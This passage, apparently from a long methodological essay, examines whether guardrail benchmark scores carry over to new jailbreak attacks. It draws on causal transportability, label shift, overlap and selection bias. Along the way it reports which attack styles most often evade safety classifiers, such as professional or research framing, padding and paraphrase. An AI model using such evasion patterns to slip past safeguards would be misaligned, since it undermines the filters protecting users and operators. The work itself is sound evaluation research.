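| Why target attacks are longer | True detection rate | Raw benchmark rate | Estimate reweighted by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers use only role-play | 50% | 70% | 62.8% |
| Attackers pad the same mix of attacks | 70% | 70% | 62.8% |

If attackers have switched to role-play, the selection node points to attack family, which affects the verdict. Adjusting for length cannot block that path because length is not on it. If attackers have padded their prompts, the selection node and attack family both point to length. The path from the selection node to the verdict is then blocked unless the evaluator adjusts for length, which opens the path and introduces the error.

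### Proofs that no adjustment exists

Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, provide a procedure that finds a formula for a treatment effect whenever the diagram permits one. To prove that no formula exists, they construct two models that both fit the diagram and produce the same available data from both populations, but give different values for the treatment effect. In their simplest example, a hidden factor influences both treatment and outcome, and a selection node points to the outcome. The probability of the outcome under treatment in the target population is 1 in one model and 1/2 in the other, and no calculation on the available data can show which is correct.

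Such a proof shows that the diagram and the available data do not determine the target value, not that the benchmark score is wrong for the target. Jalaldoust and colleagues point out that a larger sample from the source cannot fix this, so another 10,000 benchmark prompts of the same sort would not help. A different kind of data or a further assumption might determine the value.

### A diagram for prompts

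Pearl and Bareinboim's examples are about patients. The diagram below illustrates their method with prompts instead, and another evaluator might draw it differently. Each [S] marks a place where source and target could differ.

```
 [S]          [S]             [S]        [S]
  ↓            ↓               ↓          ↓
intent → harm category → attack family → text → verdict

↓
                    [S] → harm policy → label
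```

Intent is what the sender wants. Harm category is the subject of the harm, or "none" for ordinary questions, and attack family is the way the sender presents the request. Harm category and attack family together shape the text. The guardrail computes its verdict from the text, and annotators label the same text by applying the harm policy. The diagram omits arrows that skip a step, such as one from intent to text. If it included them, the evaluator would also have to hold intent fixed, which a claim limited to malicious senders already does.

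No selection node points to the verdict, because a frozen guardrail is the same function of the text wherever the text comes from. Some guardrails generate their verdicts with a little randomness, but this randomness is also the same in both populations if the settings are the same. In medicine, by contrast, the outcome depends on patients' bodies and care, which may differ between populations in unknown ways.

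A guardrail counts as frozen only if the whole installation stays the same, including the instructions around each prompt. Young ran five guardrails with seven instruction templates. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by 1.0 percentage point, but ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. A bank that installs ShieldGemma-2B with a different template from the one used on the benchmark has changed the verdict's mechanism and would need a selection node there.

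With the guardrail frozen, any difference in the error rate has to come from the texts or the labels. The target error rate is

E[L | S = 0] = Σ P(X = x | S = 0) × P(Y ≠ f(x) | X = x, S = 0),

where the sum runs over all texts x. The function f is the same in source and target, so only the frequency of each text and the label it receives can differ. If the policy stays the same, the evaluator can take the second factor from the source, which gives the formula that Jalaldoust and colleagues use when only the inputs change. Reweighting whole texts would then correct for any change in wording, provided that every target text could also occur in the benchmark.

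The available remedy depends on where the selection node points:

| Selection node points to | Difference between source and target | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Share of harmful prompts | Keep both rates and recompute accuracy |
| Harm category or attack family | Mix of attacks | Reweight the benchmark |
| Text | Wording within a family | Collect new prompts from the target |
| Harm policy | Definition of harm | Relabel the prompts |

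Pearl and Bareinboim exclude differences caused by sampling two groups under different criteria, so how builders select benchmark prompts needs separate treatment.

### A change in the class mix

The simplest difference is a change in the share of harmful prompts, while harmful and benign prompts each remain the same sort of text. Statisticians call this label shift or prior probability shift. The detection rate and false alarm rate stay the same, because each describes only one class. Only accuracy needs recalculating, by putting the target's share of harmful prompts, π*, into the earlier formula.

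For a guardrail that detects 90% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of benign ones, the results are as follows:

| Harmful share of the set | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94.9% | 26.9% |
| 38% | 93.1% | 91.7% |
| 62% (Young's public prompts, 800 of 1,300) | 91.9% | 96.6% |
| 93% (Young's new prompts, 135 of 145) | 90.3% | 99.6% |

The change in accuracy equals the change in the harmful share multiplied by the gap between the guardrail's accuracy on harmful prompts and its accuracy on benign ones. Here the gap is only five points, so moving from the public mix to the new one lowers accuracy by 1.6 points. A community-built version of LlamaGuard had a much wider gap, catching 4.5% of harmful prompts and passing 99.4% of benign ones over Young's whole test set. If those two rates stayed fixed, its accuracy would fall from 41% with the public mix to 11% with the new one, although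 it would be no worse at recognising attacks.

Precision is even more sensitive to the class mix, which also affects F1 because F1 is calculated from precision. A guardrail whose flags are almost always right on a benchmark may be wrong about most of the prompts it flags in a product with few attackers. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows that, across all thresholds, the class mix changes the curve of precision against detection rate but not the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate.

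An evaluator can sometimes estimate π* without labels. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) infers the new class mix from a classifier's outputs on unlabelled data, and the classifier need not be accurate. With two classes, the calculation is

π* = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

If the guardrail above flags 9.25% of a bank's traffic, the harmful share is (0.0925 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 5%. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that such corrections work well when only the class mix changes, because the source's two rates are still good estimates for the target.

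Otherwise, they can be badly wrong. Suppose 10% of the traffic is harmful, but the attacks are new and the guardrail detects only 45% of them. It flags 0.10 × 45% + 0.90 × 5% = 9% of the traffic, and the formula gives a harmful share of 4.7%. The evaluator would conclude that attacks are rare, when in fact the guardrail is missing more than half of them.

### Why the direction of causation matters

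Whether the two rates stay the same when the class mix changes depends on whether the class causes the text or the text causes the class. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing et al., 2012) distinguishes causal prediction, which infers an effect from its cause, from anticausal prediction, which infers a cause from its effect. Reading handwritten digits is anticausal because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image that the classifier receives.

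The argument assumes that the mechanism that turns a cause into an effect is independent of how often each cause occurs. For example, people do not change their handwriting because 7s have become more common. If only the mix of digits changes, P(image | digit) stays the same, but P(digit | image) changes because an ambiguous scrawl is now more likely to be a 7. In causal prediction, where the input causes the output, P(output | input) is the stable quantity, and a change in the inputs gives no reason to expect it to change.

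Guardrails resemble the handwriting case if the class is the sender's intent, because someone first wants to commit fraud and then writes a prompt. If fraudsters become more common but write as they did before, the guardrail catches the same share of their prompts. An ambiguous question about how a bank verifies callers becomes more likely to come from a fraudster, but the detection rate does not depend on that probability.

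Benchmark labels complicate this, since annotators usually assign them after reading the text. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) lists intent classification among the tasks that can be either causal or anticausal. It is anticausal if the writer states an intent before writing, and causal if other people annotate the finished text. Benchmarks of prompts that testers set out to make harmful fit the anticausal case, and benchmarks built from labelled chat logs fit the causal one. Many evaluations combine the two. Young's test set, for example, mixes purpose-written attacks with jailbreaks collected from the wild.

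If a fixed policy gives every text exactly one label, P(label | text) is the same in source and target. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that when labels are deterministic, P(text | label) can be stable too. But it can also change. For example, the prompts that a policy labels harmful may come partly from criminals and partly from curious teenagers, who write more openly and are easier to catch. If the number of criminals doubles, the mix of harmful texts changes and their detection rate falls. A detection rate measured per label carries over to the target only if the label matches the writer's intent, or if everyone whose prompts receive the same label writes alike.

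The independence assumption can also fail. Schölkopf and colleagues find the assumption plausible for a mechanism of nature that "does not care what we feed into it". Jin and colleagues give the counterexample of a classroom, where someone who knows the person answering may adjust the question. An attacker who has studied the guardrail can adjust prompts in the same way.

None of this makes anticausal prediction inherently fragile. Jalaldoust and colleagues simulated three classifiers in two source populations and one target:

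| What the classifier used | Error in the two sources | Error in the target |
|---|---|---|
| The label's direct causes and an unstable feature | 1% and 4% | 49% |
| The label's direct causes only | 20% and 20% | 20% |
| One effect of the label | 3% and 5% | 4% |

The classifier with the best source scores failed in the target because the mechanism behind its unstable feature changed there. An evaluator who compared only source error would therefore have chosen the worst of the three classifiers. The classifier that relied on an effect of the label did well everywhere, because the mechanism that produced this effect stayed the same.

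### A change in harm categories or attack families

Suppose attackers in the target favour different harms or ways of presenting them than the benchmark does, but each kind of attack is written the same way in both. The selection nodes then point to harm category and attack family. Every path from the nodes to the verdict passes through those two variables, so recording them blocks the paths. The evaluator can then reweight the benchmark's detection rates as in the earlier example of direct and professionally framed requests, using each combination of harm category and attack family as a stratum. Recording family alone may not be enough, because a guardrail might catch role-play about weapons more often than role-play about fraud. The evaluator must reweight the false alarm rate separately, over the kinds of benign prompt.

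The possible effect of a change in mix is large. Across the guardrails that Young tested, the average share of attacks missed varied greatly by kind:

| Kind of attack | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Categories in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark | 7.8% to 24.4% |
| Jailbreaks collected from the wild (public) | 45.9% |
| New requests framed as research | 73.8% |
| New requests framed as corporate business | 87.3% |

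However, reweighting can only produce a rate between the lowest and highest of the rates being averaged. With only the public prompts, divided as they are here, no choice of weights would predict that a guardrail misses more than 45.9% of attacks. The miss rate on the professionally framed requests is well outside that range, so a change in the mix of public categories cannot account for it. These requests either belong to families that the public sets lack or are familiar requests in new wording.

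Whether a difference counts as a change of wording or a change of mix depends partly on how finely the evaluator divides prompts into families. If "professional framing" is one family, a shift from research requests to corporate ones is a change of wording within it. If research and corporate requests are separate families, the same shift is a change of mix, and the evaluator can adjust for it by reweighting as long as the benchmark contains both. Using finer families therefore makes it possible to adjust for more differences, but it leaves fewer benchmark prompts in each family and none in some.

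### New wording within a family

When real attackers write the same family of attack differently than the benchmark does, the selection node points directly to the prompt text. Its path to the verdict does not pass through harm category or attack family, so adjusting for them does not block it, and no set of weights on families can correct the score.

The earlier example shows why. On the benchmark, the guardrail detected 95% of direct requests and 40% of professionally framed ones. These two families made up 30% and 70% of the target's attacks. Suppose the professionally framed requests may be worded differently in the target. If the guardrail catches none of them there, its overall detection rate is 28.5%. If it catches them all, the rate is 98.5%. Both possibilities fit the benchmark results and the target's family shares, so those data cannot determine the rate. Bareinboim and Pearl use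 the same two-model argument for treatment effects.

*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) proves a general version of this point for labels. If P(label | full features) is the same in two populations, the relationship between the label and a coarser summary of the features is guaranteed to be the same only if the summary is "sufficient", meaning that it keeps all the information the full features contain about the label. Similar reasoning applies to a guardrail's errors. Because a guardrail either catches or misses a given text, attack family would be sufficient only if the guardrail caught every attack in a family or none of them. A 40% detection rate within a family shows that detection also depends on an attack's wording.

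Research on other uses of language models also suggests that wording can matter when the substance does not change. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote many versions of seven economic decision tasks, varying the framing and style but not the payoffs. They fitted a simple model of a language model's choices to some versions and used it to predict choices in another. It often predicted worse than the same kind of model fitted directly to the new version. The researchers prove that the simple model's error would carry over to the new version if behaviour depended only on the payoffs and the distribution of payoffs stayed the same. Their tasks did not involve guardrails, but many guardrails are themselves language models, and an evaluator who records only attack family makes a similar assumption about them.

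The remedy is to run the guardrail on labelled prompts from the target, which is not yet possible for next year's attacks. Pearl and Bareinboim call a quantity "trivially transportable" when researchers can estimate it from the target alone. The benchmark may still be useful for families whose wording has not changed. In the example, the evaluator could keep the 95% rate for direct requests and collect 100 new professionally framed requests. If the guardrail catches 25 of them, the estimate is 0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 25% = 46%, with a margin of error of about six points.

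### A different harm policy

A change in harm policy, which is where the selection node points, changes the texts' labels but not the texts. The new labels cannot be derived from the old ones alone, so the evaluator has to relabel the existing texts under the target's policy but does not need new attacks.

Take the benchmark from the first example, in which the guardrail flagged 320 of 400 harmful prompts and 30 of 600 benign ones. Suppose the bank's policy permits 50 of the prompts that the benchmark calls harmful, and the guardrail had flagged 20 of those. The verdicts stay the same, but the counts change:

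| | Benchmark's policy | Bank's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 320 / 400 = 80% | 300 / 350 = 85.7% |
| False alarm rate | 30 / 600 = 5% | 50 / 650 = 7.7% |
| Accuracy | 89% | 90% |

Accuracy barely changes, although the false alarm rate rises by more than half. Relabelling can't fill gaps in the benchmark's coverage. If a gaming forum bans posts about cheating and the benchmark contains no such posts, what the forum counts as harmful includes prompts on which the guardrail hasn't been tested.

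If a guardrail reads the policy as part of its input, the diagram gains an arrow from harm policy to verdict, and the evaluator has to rerun the guardrail under the new policy as well as relabel the prompts. Good performance under one policy is weak evidence of good performance under another. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which tested guardrails for images, found that models could often detect risky content but did not consistently change their decision when a different policy applied to the same image. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) observes that existing safety benchmarks typically use a single fixed policy, and trains and tests image guardrails under five.

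When several of these differences occur together, the evaluator should relabel first, because the new policy determines which prompts count as attacks and so the mix of attacks. The evaluator should then reweight by category and family, and apply the target's class mix last, when calculating accuracy. If the wording within a family has also changed, the result for that family will still be wrong until someone tests the guardrail on new examples of it.

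## Can both conditions hold for prompts written in free text?

Conditional exchangeability is more plausible when an evaluator records more about each prompt, because prompts with the same record are then more likely to be equally hard for the guardrail. But a more detailed record makes overlap less likely, because the benchmark must contain a match for every prompt in the target. Both conditions can hold only if some summary of the text captures what causes the guardrail's errors and is still coarse enough for the benchmark to cover the new attacks.

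### From whole texts to a few categories

Suppose the covariates Z are the complete text. A frozen guardrail gives each text one verdict, and a fixed harm policy gives it one label, apart from disagreements between annotators. A given prompt therefore has the same chance of an error in source and target, so exchangeability holds almost automatically. But overlap requires that every attack in the target could also have appeared word for word in the benchmark. The benchmark does not contain the text of a new attack, so it provides no measured error rate for that attack.

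The formal condition would hold if the benchmark's builders could in principle have written almost any text, but that wouldn't help in practice. If they had a one in a trillion chance of writing a particular attack, the attack's weight would be enormous, and the benchmark would almost certainly not include it.

Now suppose Z is only a harm category and an attack family. Ten categories and six families make 60 strata, and a benchmark of 3,000 attacks could have 50 in each. Overlap is realistic, but the evaluator must assume, for example, that role-play attacks about fraud are as easy to catch in the target as in the benchmark, even if people word them very differently.

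Between these extremes, each added covariate tends to reduce the overlap between source and target, which makes the estimate less precise. In *Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap*, Clivio, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) measure poor overlap by the average squared weight in the source, E[w(Z)² | S = 1]. It equals 1 when the two populations have the same covariate distribution and grows as their distributions diverge. They study treatment effects but note that their results extend to transportability. A common rule of thumb divides the number of source prompts by this average to get an effective sample size, the number of unweighted prompts that would give a similarly precise estimate.

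The earlier example of direct and professionally framed requests shows the trade-off. The guardrail caught 60% of the short framed requests and 20% of the long ones, and long ones were more common in the target, where the true detection rate was 45.3%. For a benchmark of 1,000 attacks:

| Covariates recorded | Average squared weight | Effective sample size | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
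| None | 1.00 | 1,000 | 84.0% |
| Framing | 2.56 | 390 | 56.5% |
| Framing and length | 4.13 | 242 | 45.3% |

Recording length removes an error of 11.2 points and leaves the evaluator with less usable data. Clivio and colleagues give a formula for such errors. In the terms used here, with φ(X) for the recorded summary of the text, it is

true target rate − estimated rate = E[Cov(detection rate, weight | φ(X)) | S = 1].

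Among prompts with the same summary, the covariance is between how often the guardrail catches a prompt and how much more common that prompt is in the target than in the benchmark. Here it is −0.56 for framed requests and zero for direct ones. Framed requests are 20% of the benchmark, so the error is 0.20 × −0.56, or −11.2 percentage points.

### Why overlap gets harder as covariates multiply

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, examine what overlap demands when there are many covariates. Their two groups are treated and untreated patients, which correspond here to benchmark and target prompts. They study strict overlap, which requires that for some fixed η above zero,

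η ≤ P(S = 1 | Z) ≤ 1 − η.

Standard methods need this stronger condition to guarantee precise estimates, because a probability close to zero produces a very large weight. Transport needs only the lower limit, and the researchers note that many of their results can be adapted to one-sided versions.

The intuition is that every covariate is a clue to which population a prompt came from. A single clue may be weak, but many together can give the answer away. Suppose each of many independent yes/no features occurs in 50% of benchmark attacks and 60% of target attacks. The table shows how accurately the best possible classifier could tell the two populations apart in an even mix, and what remains of a benchmark of 1,000 attacks after weighting:

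| Number of features | Accuracy of the best classifier | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 962 |
| 10 | 63% | 676 |
| 50 | 76% | 141 |
| 100 | 84% | 20 |
| 200 | 92% | Less than 1 |

Although no single feature differs by more than ten percentage points, 200 such features together make the benchmark useless for this purpose. D'Amour and colleagues prove that, under strict overlap, the average difference between the two groups' feature means can be at most a constant divided by the square root of the number of features, unless the features are strongly correlated. With η at 10%, equal-sized groups and independent features that each occur in half of the benchmark's prompts, the average difference can be at most 13 percentage points for 100 features and 1.3 points for 10,000. To meet the second limit, real benchmarks and attacks would need almost identical feature means.

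If a few underlying factors determine most of the features, extra features add little new information about where a prompt came from, and the limit need not shrink. Text features are often correlated in this way, as length is with the number of sentences. Overlap can also hold in many dimensions if the populations differ only in a simple summary of the prompts, such as attack family. If attackers change only how often they use each family, and write the attacks within it as before, overlap in attack family is enough. But this assumes no new wording, which is often what makes an attack novel.

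An evaluator with a sample of target prompts can check overlap by training a classifier to separate them from benchmark prompts. D'Amour and colleagues show that under strict overlap no classifier can be right more than 1 − η of the time. Suppose a classifier is right 99% of the time on an even mix, so that it misclassifies two of 200 prompts, 100 from each population. Even if both errors are benchmark prompts mistaken for target prompts, the prompts it classifies as target are 50 times as common in the target population as in the benchmark. Estimates for almost the whole target would then depend on about 2% of the benchmark.

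A common response is trimming, which means discarding prompts that have no close counterpart in the other population. If a classifier can tell the two populations apart with 99% accuracy, an evaluator who keeps only prompts with at least a 10% chance of belonging to each population would retain at most 10% of the pooled set. Trimming also changes the question, because it discards the attacks least like the benchmark, which are the most important to include in a claim about novel attacks.

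The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the same tension between the two conditions, but notes that extra covariates do not always help exchangeability. In the earlier example, adjusting for prompt length introduced an error when attackers had only padded their prompts.

### What a clean result leaves open

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows that, without a linking assumption, even a perfect benchmark result puts no limit on the target's failure rate. Its example is a region of prompts that is very rare in the test population and very common in deployment. Suppose a guardrail misses every attack of one family, which makes up 1 in 10,000 source attacks and 90% of target attacks. A benchmark of 520 attacks, the size of AdvBench, would show no misses about 95% of the time. The usual calculation from such a result gives a 95% upper limit of 0.57%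 on the miss rate in the source, but the guardrail misses at least 90% of attacks in the target.

A linking assumption fills this gap by limiting how different the populations can be. If no kind of attack were more than ten times as common in the target as in the source, the target's miss rate could be at most ten times the source's, and the upper limit would be 5.7%. But an evaluator can't choose the factor freely. If a classifier separated the populations as well as the one above, the factor would have to be at least 50, and the upper limit would be at least 28.5%.

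In the same paper's comparison of AdvBench and HarmBench with real user queries from the LMSYS-Chat-1M collection, the benchmark prompts were more similar to each other than to the queries, to nearly the same degree in meaning as in vocabulary. Their average similarity in meaning was 0.19 to each other and 0.055 to the queries, compared with 0.18 and 0.057 in vocabulary, so the separation is not just a matter of word choice. On two measures of distance between whole collections, however, the benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the user queries (0.014 to 0.020).

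Those queries were ordinary traffic, so the distance between benchmark prompts and real attacks is still unknown. A benchmark of attacks could be far from everyday questions and close to what attackers send, as its designers intend. Measuring that distance would require a large public collection of real attacks, and the author knows of none.

### Sentence embeddings as covariates

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. An embedding is more detailed than a category but less specific than the full text, so it seems like a natural compromise between them. It can also place a new attack near known attacks that share none of its wording.

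In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) used embeddings this way to estimate how people would rate a chatbot's answers in a target population. They converted each exchange into an embedding and compressed it to 15 numbers, chosen to preserve information about both the ratings and the population the exchange came from. They assumed that exchanges with the same 15 numbers, rated by people with the same characteristics, would get the same distribution of ratings in source and target.

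In one test, each source exchange involved a single type of harm, while the target exchanges involved several. On a four-point scale of harmfulness, the unadjusted source average was off by 0.10. Weighting alone increased the error to 0.17 because the weights estimated from text varied so much. A method that combined weights with a model of the ratings reduced the error to 0.02, although its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 86% of the time. The researchers could also control how many target exchanges appeared in the source sample, which is impossible with attacks that haven't happened yet.

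Clivio and colleagues prove that replacing covariates with any summary of them never worsens overlap on their measure. A summary that gives every prompt the same value has perfect overlap, but adjusting for it gives the same result as using the raw score. Good overlap is therefore no evidence that an embedding is adequate. The embedding also has to keep every feature that both affects the guardrail's errors and differs between benchmark and target.

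Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, summarize a text by keeping the information that helps predict the outcome. One of their examples is how an email's politeness affects the time it takes to get a reply. Adjusting for the whole email violates overlap, because the text completely determines whether it is polite. They instead train a language model to predict the reply time from the text, both if the email is polite and if it is not, and adjust only for those two predictions. This discards information that reveals only the email's tone. The method works if a small summary contains everything that affects both tone and reply time.

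The equivalent for a guardrail would be a summary trained to predict its errors. The ideal summary is the probability that the guardrail gets a given text wrong. But the evaluator has to learn the summary from labelled benchmark prompts and then apply it to attacks unlike them. If the guardrail fails on the new attacks for a reason that never arose in the benchmark, the evaluator could not have learned to include that reason in the summary.

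Adjusting for a badly learned summary can produce larger errors than adjusting for the full covariates. Clivio and colleagues tested summaries that predicted the outcome in simulations with poor overlap. The typical error of a weighted estimate was 3.59 with the full covariates, 0.96 with a summary from a prediction model that suited the data, and 4.46 with one from an unsuitable model. Accuracy on more prompts from the same collections is also weak reassurance. *False Sense of Security* (2025) warns of this for detectors that read a language model's internal representations, because researchers have mostly reported their near-perfect accuracy on prompts from the training datasets.

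A more specific problem with general-purpose embeddings is that they emphasise meaning, while guardrails also react to wording. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a language model paraphrase chatbot responses and ran six guardrails on the results. At least one paraphrase reversed the verdict for 36% to 75% of the responses a guardrail had confidently rated unsafe, depending on the guardrail, but for under 1% of those confidently rated safe. The same language model checked that the paraphrases kept the meaning, so some reversals may reflect its mistakes, and the experiment did not test users' prompts. Still, an embedding that treats a response and its paraphrase as equivalent cannot explain why a guardrail flags one and passes the other.

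Whether an embedding is suitable therefore depends on the guardrail. Pinneri and Louizos trained the guardrails to give paraphrases consistent scores, and the average reversal rate for the larger version of IBM's Granite Guardian fell from 27.9% to 9.1%. This makes it more plausible that texts with the same meaning get the same verdict. But the improvement did not extend to every style. When the researchers rewrote responses in styles absent from the training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk, the same guardrail's reversal rate among confidently safe responses rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

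### Distance is not a measure of error

Embeddings also make it easy to calculate how far a set of new attacks is from a benchmark, but a small distance doesn't guarantee that the benchmark score will carry over. Distance reflects only how the mix of prompts changes, not how often the guardrail fails on each kind, so a small shift toward the kinds it often misclassifies can raise its error rate sharply.

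Evidence from image classifiers is mixed on whether distance from a reference set predicts accuracy. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) measured distance using the classifier's own learned features and found that accuracy fell steadily as distance grew, with a rank correlation of about −0.91. The relationship was close enough to predict accuracy without labels. In *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (2023), however, two sets of altered photographs were almost equally far from the reference set, at 223.36 and 224.04, but accuracy was 61.06% on one and 46.99% on the other.

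A closer analogue to guardrails is a classifier that detects machine-written text. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) took detectors trained on ChatGPT's output and tested them on text from five other language models. Performance tended to drop less on text from models whose output was further from ChatGPT's in an embedding. The six correlations between distance and performance drop ranged from −0.30 to −0.44, although only one was statistically significant. For example, one detector's score, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, dropped by 0.085 on text from Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the closest models, but by 0.009 on text from Llama-2-13b, which was further away.

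These results come from few models and small samples, so they don't establish that nearby text is generally harder. They do show that an evaluator needs evidence linking distance to error for the specific guardrail and kind of change being evaluated. A relationship found when attackers switch topics may not hold when they switch style.

### Extrapolating with a model of the errors

The strongest objection to this argument is that scientists often extrapolate, and that they need overlap only if they assume nothing about how errors vary. D'Amour and colleagues accept this point for treatment effects. If a treatment has the same effect on everyone, for example, researchers can measure it wherever the groups overlap and apply the result elsewhere. The equivalent assumption for a guardrail would be a constant error rate. Young's results rule this out, because the average share of attacks missed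 ranged from 7.8% to 45.9% across kinds of public prompt. A more realistic model would let the error rate change with the text in a regular way.

Suppose a guardrail detects 90% of benchmark attacks that are 100 words long, 80% of those that are 300 words long and 70% of those that are 500 words long. No benchmark attack is longer than 500 words, but the target attacks are 1,000 words long. A straight line through the three rates predicts 45% detection for the target attacks. A curve that follows the same line to 500 words and then levels off predicts 70%. Both models fit the benchmark rates perfectly, so the 25-point difference between their predictions comes from the choice of model.

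Estimating between known cases (interpolation) is usually safer than estimating beyond them (extrapolation). *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) describes a way to check that a new case lies between known ones, by testing whether it falls inside their convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. If length is the only covariate, a new attack passes when its length is between those of the shortest and longest benchmark attacks. With many covariates, such as the hundreds of numbers in an embedding, few new cases pass.

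Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, give the best defence of extrapolation. Their example is a clinic that wants to know whether text messages offering home test kits for sexually transmitted infections would lead more patients to get tested than messages offering walk-in tests. The researchers had a trial from another clinic and removed the women from its data, while 57% of the patients at the clinic in question were women. They compare three ways to proceed, each of which has a counterpart for guardrails:

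| Clinical option | Guardrail counterpart |
|---|---|
| Limit the claim to men | Limit the claim to attack families in the benchmark |
| Stop adjusting for gender | Assume that new families are as easy to catch as known ones |
| Add a model, based on outside knowledge, of how women's results differ | Add a model of how detection differs for new families |

Zivich and colleagues argue that the first two options are special cases of the third, even though the third seems to require the most assumptions. Applying the result of either one to all patients means setting the difference between men and women to exactly zero. Someone who quotes a raw benchmark score for new attacks is likewise using a rather extreme extrapolation model. An explicit model can at least include a range of plausible differences. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) extends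 the approach to covariates such as length by treating the range that the study covers separately from the range it does not.

In the clinic example, only the third option answered the original question accurately, using a well-chosen model. The researchers had estimated the difference between men and women from the full trial, including the women they had removed, to represent accurate outside knowledge. An evaluator has no such data on future attacks. Without evidence for a model, the benchmark supports only bounds that allow for anything from complete success to complete failure on the prompts it doesn't cover.

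Evidence for a model is sometimes easy to get. To choose between the two predictions for long attacks, the evaluator could pad existing benchmark attacks to 1,000 words and run the guardrail on them. This would show how padding affects detection, though attacks that are long for another reason might behave differently. The evaluator can't run a comparable experiment for a family of attacks that nobody has thought of, because they don't know which feature to vary.

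## How does the choice of benchmark prompts break the conditions?

Benchmark builders write prompts, copy them from forums or generate them with software, then discard those that fail some test, rather than drawing at random from the attacks that products receive. Each step favours certain attacks, and this selection bias makes the prompts that enter the benchmark systematically different from those left out. Exchangeability fails if, within a stratum, the builders favour attacks that are unusually easy or hard for the guardrail. Overlap fails if their rules exclude a kind of attack altogether.

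Prompts enter public sets by five main routes:

| Route | Condition most at risk | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Success against an earlier model | Exchangeability, if the guardrail shares that model's weaknesses | Detection rate too low |
| Agreement of a judge or filter | Overlap, for ambiguous prompts | Detection rate too high |
| Circulation on forums | Overlap, for attacks kept private | Detection rate too high for newer guardrails |
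| Authors' ideas of harm | Overlap, for harms they did not consider | Detection rate usually too high |
| Separate sources for harmful and benign prompts | Exchangeability, for benign prompts | False alarm rate too low or too high, depending on the source |

### Attacks that beat an earlier model

Many public attacks come from experiments in which researchers attacked a particular language model and kept the attempts that worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack method as a process with three inputs: a system to attack, a set of harmful requests and a judge of success. Changing any of these inputs can change the resulting attacks.

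Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, tried four kinds of attack on the same 100 harmful requests. If an evaluator kept only the attempts that succeeded against one model, the success rates they report would produce these mixes:

| Kind of attack | Kept if it beat Vicuna | Kept if it beat Llama-2 | Kept if it beat GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by another language model | 21% | 0% | 29% |
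| Optimised suffix | 24% | 3% | 3% |
| Popular forum template | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Template with random search | 27% | 97% | 67% |

The forum template worked on 90% of the requests with Vicuna, an open chatbot that seldom refuses, and on none with Llama-2 or GPT-4. A test set of only the attacks that worked on GPT-4 would therefore contain no such templates, and overlap would fail if real attackers still used them. The Vicuna set contains all four kinds, so reweighting could correct its mix.

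Selecting attacks by their success against an older guardrail has a similar effect. Suppose direct requests and role-play attacks are equally common. An old guardrail detects 90% of the direct requests and 50% of the role-play attacks, and a new one detects 95% and 60%. Suppose also that their errors are independent within each kind, so that a miss by the old guardrail makes a miss by the new one no more likely. For 2,000 attacks, the (invented) numbers that the new guardrail detects are:

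| Test set | Direct requests | Role-play attacks | New guardrail's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 950 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 77.5% |
| Attacks that the old guardrail missed | 95 of 100 | 300 of 500 | 65.8% |
| Attacks that the old guardrail caught | 855 of 900 | 300 of 500 | 82.5% |

The new guardrail's true detection rate is 77.5%. It scores lower on the attacks the old one missed because five in six of them are role-play attacks, which both guardrails detect less often. It detects each kind of attack at the same rate in all three sets, so reweighting by kind corrects both figures to 0.50 × 95% + 0.50 × 60% = 77.5%.

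Independent errors are unlikely in practice, because guardrails trained on similar data probably struggle with similar wording. Suppose the new guardrail still misses 50 direct requests and 400 role-play attacks, but the old one also missed 20 of those direct requests and 300 of those role-play attacks. With independent errors, the numbers would have been 5 and 200. The table compares both cases with the extreme one, in which the old guardrail also missed everything that the new one misses:

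| Test set | Errors within each kind | Raw score | Reweighted by kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old guardrail's misses | Independent | 65.8% | 77.5% |
| | Partly shared | 46.7% | 60.0% |
| | Fully shared | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Old guardrail's catches | Independent | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| | Partly shared | 90.7% | 88.3% |
| | Fully shared | 100% | 100% |

When a new guardrail shares errors with an earlier one, the attacks that the earlier one missed are unusually hard for the new one, even compared with other attacks of the same kind, and the attacks that it caught are unusually easy. Reweighting by kind can't correct for this, because the difference is within each kind. The new guardrail therefore looks worse than it is when tested on the earlier one's misses, and better than it is when tested on the attacks the earlier one caught.

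### Test sets built against one model

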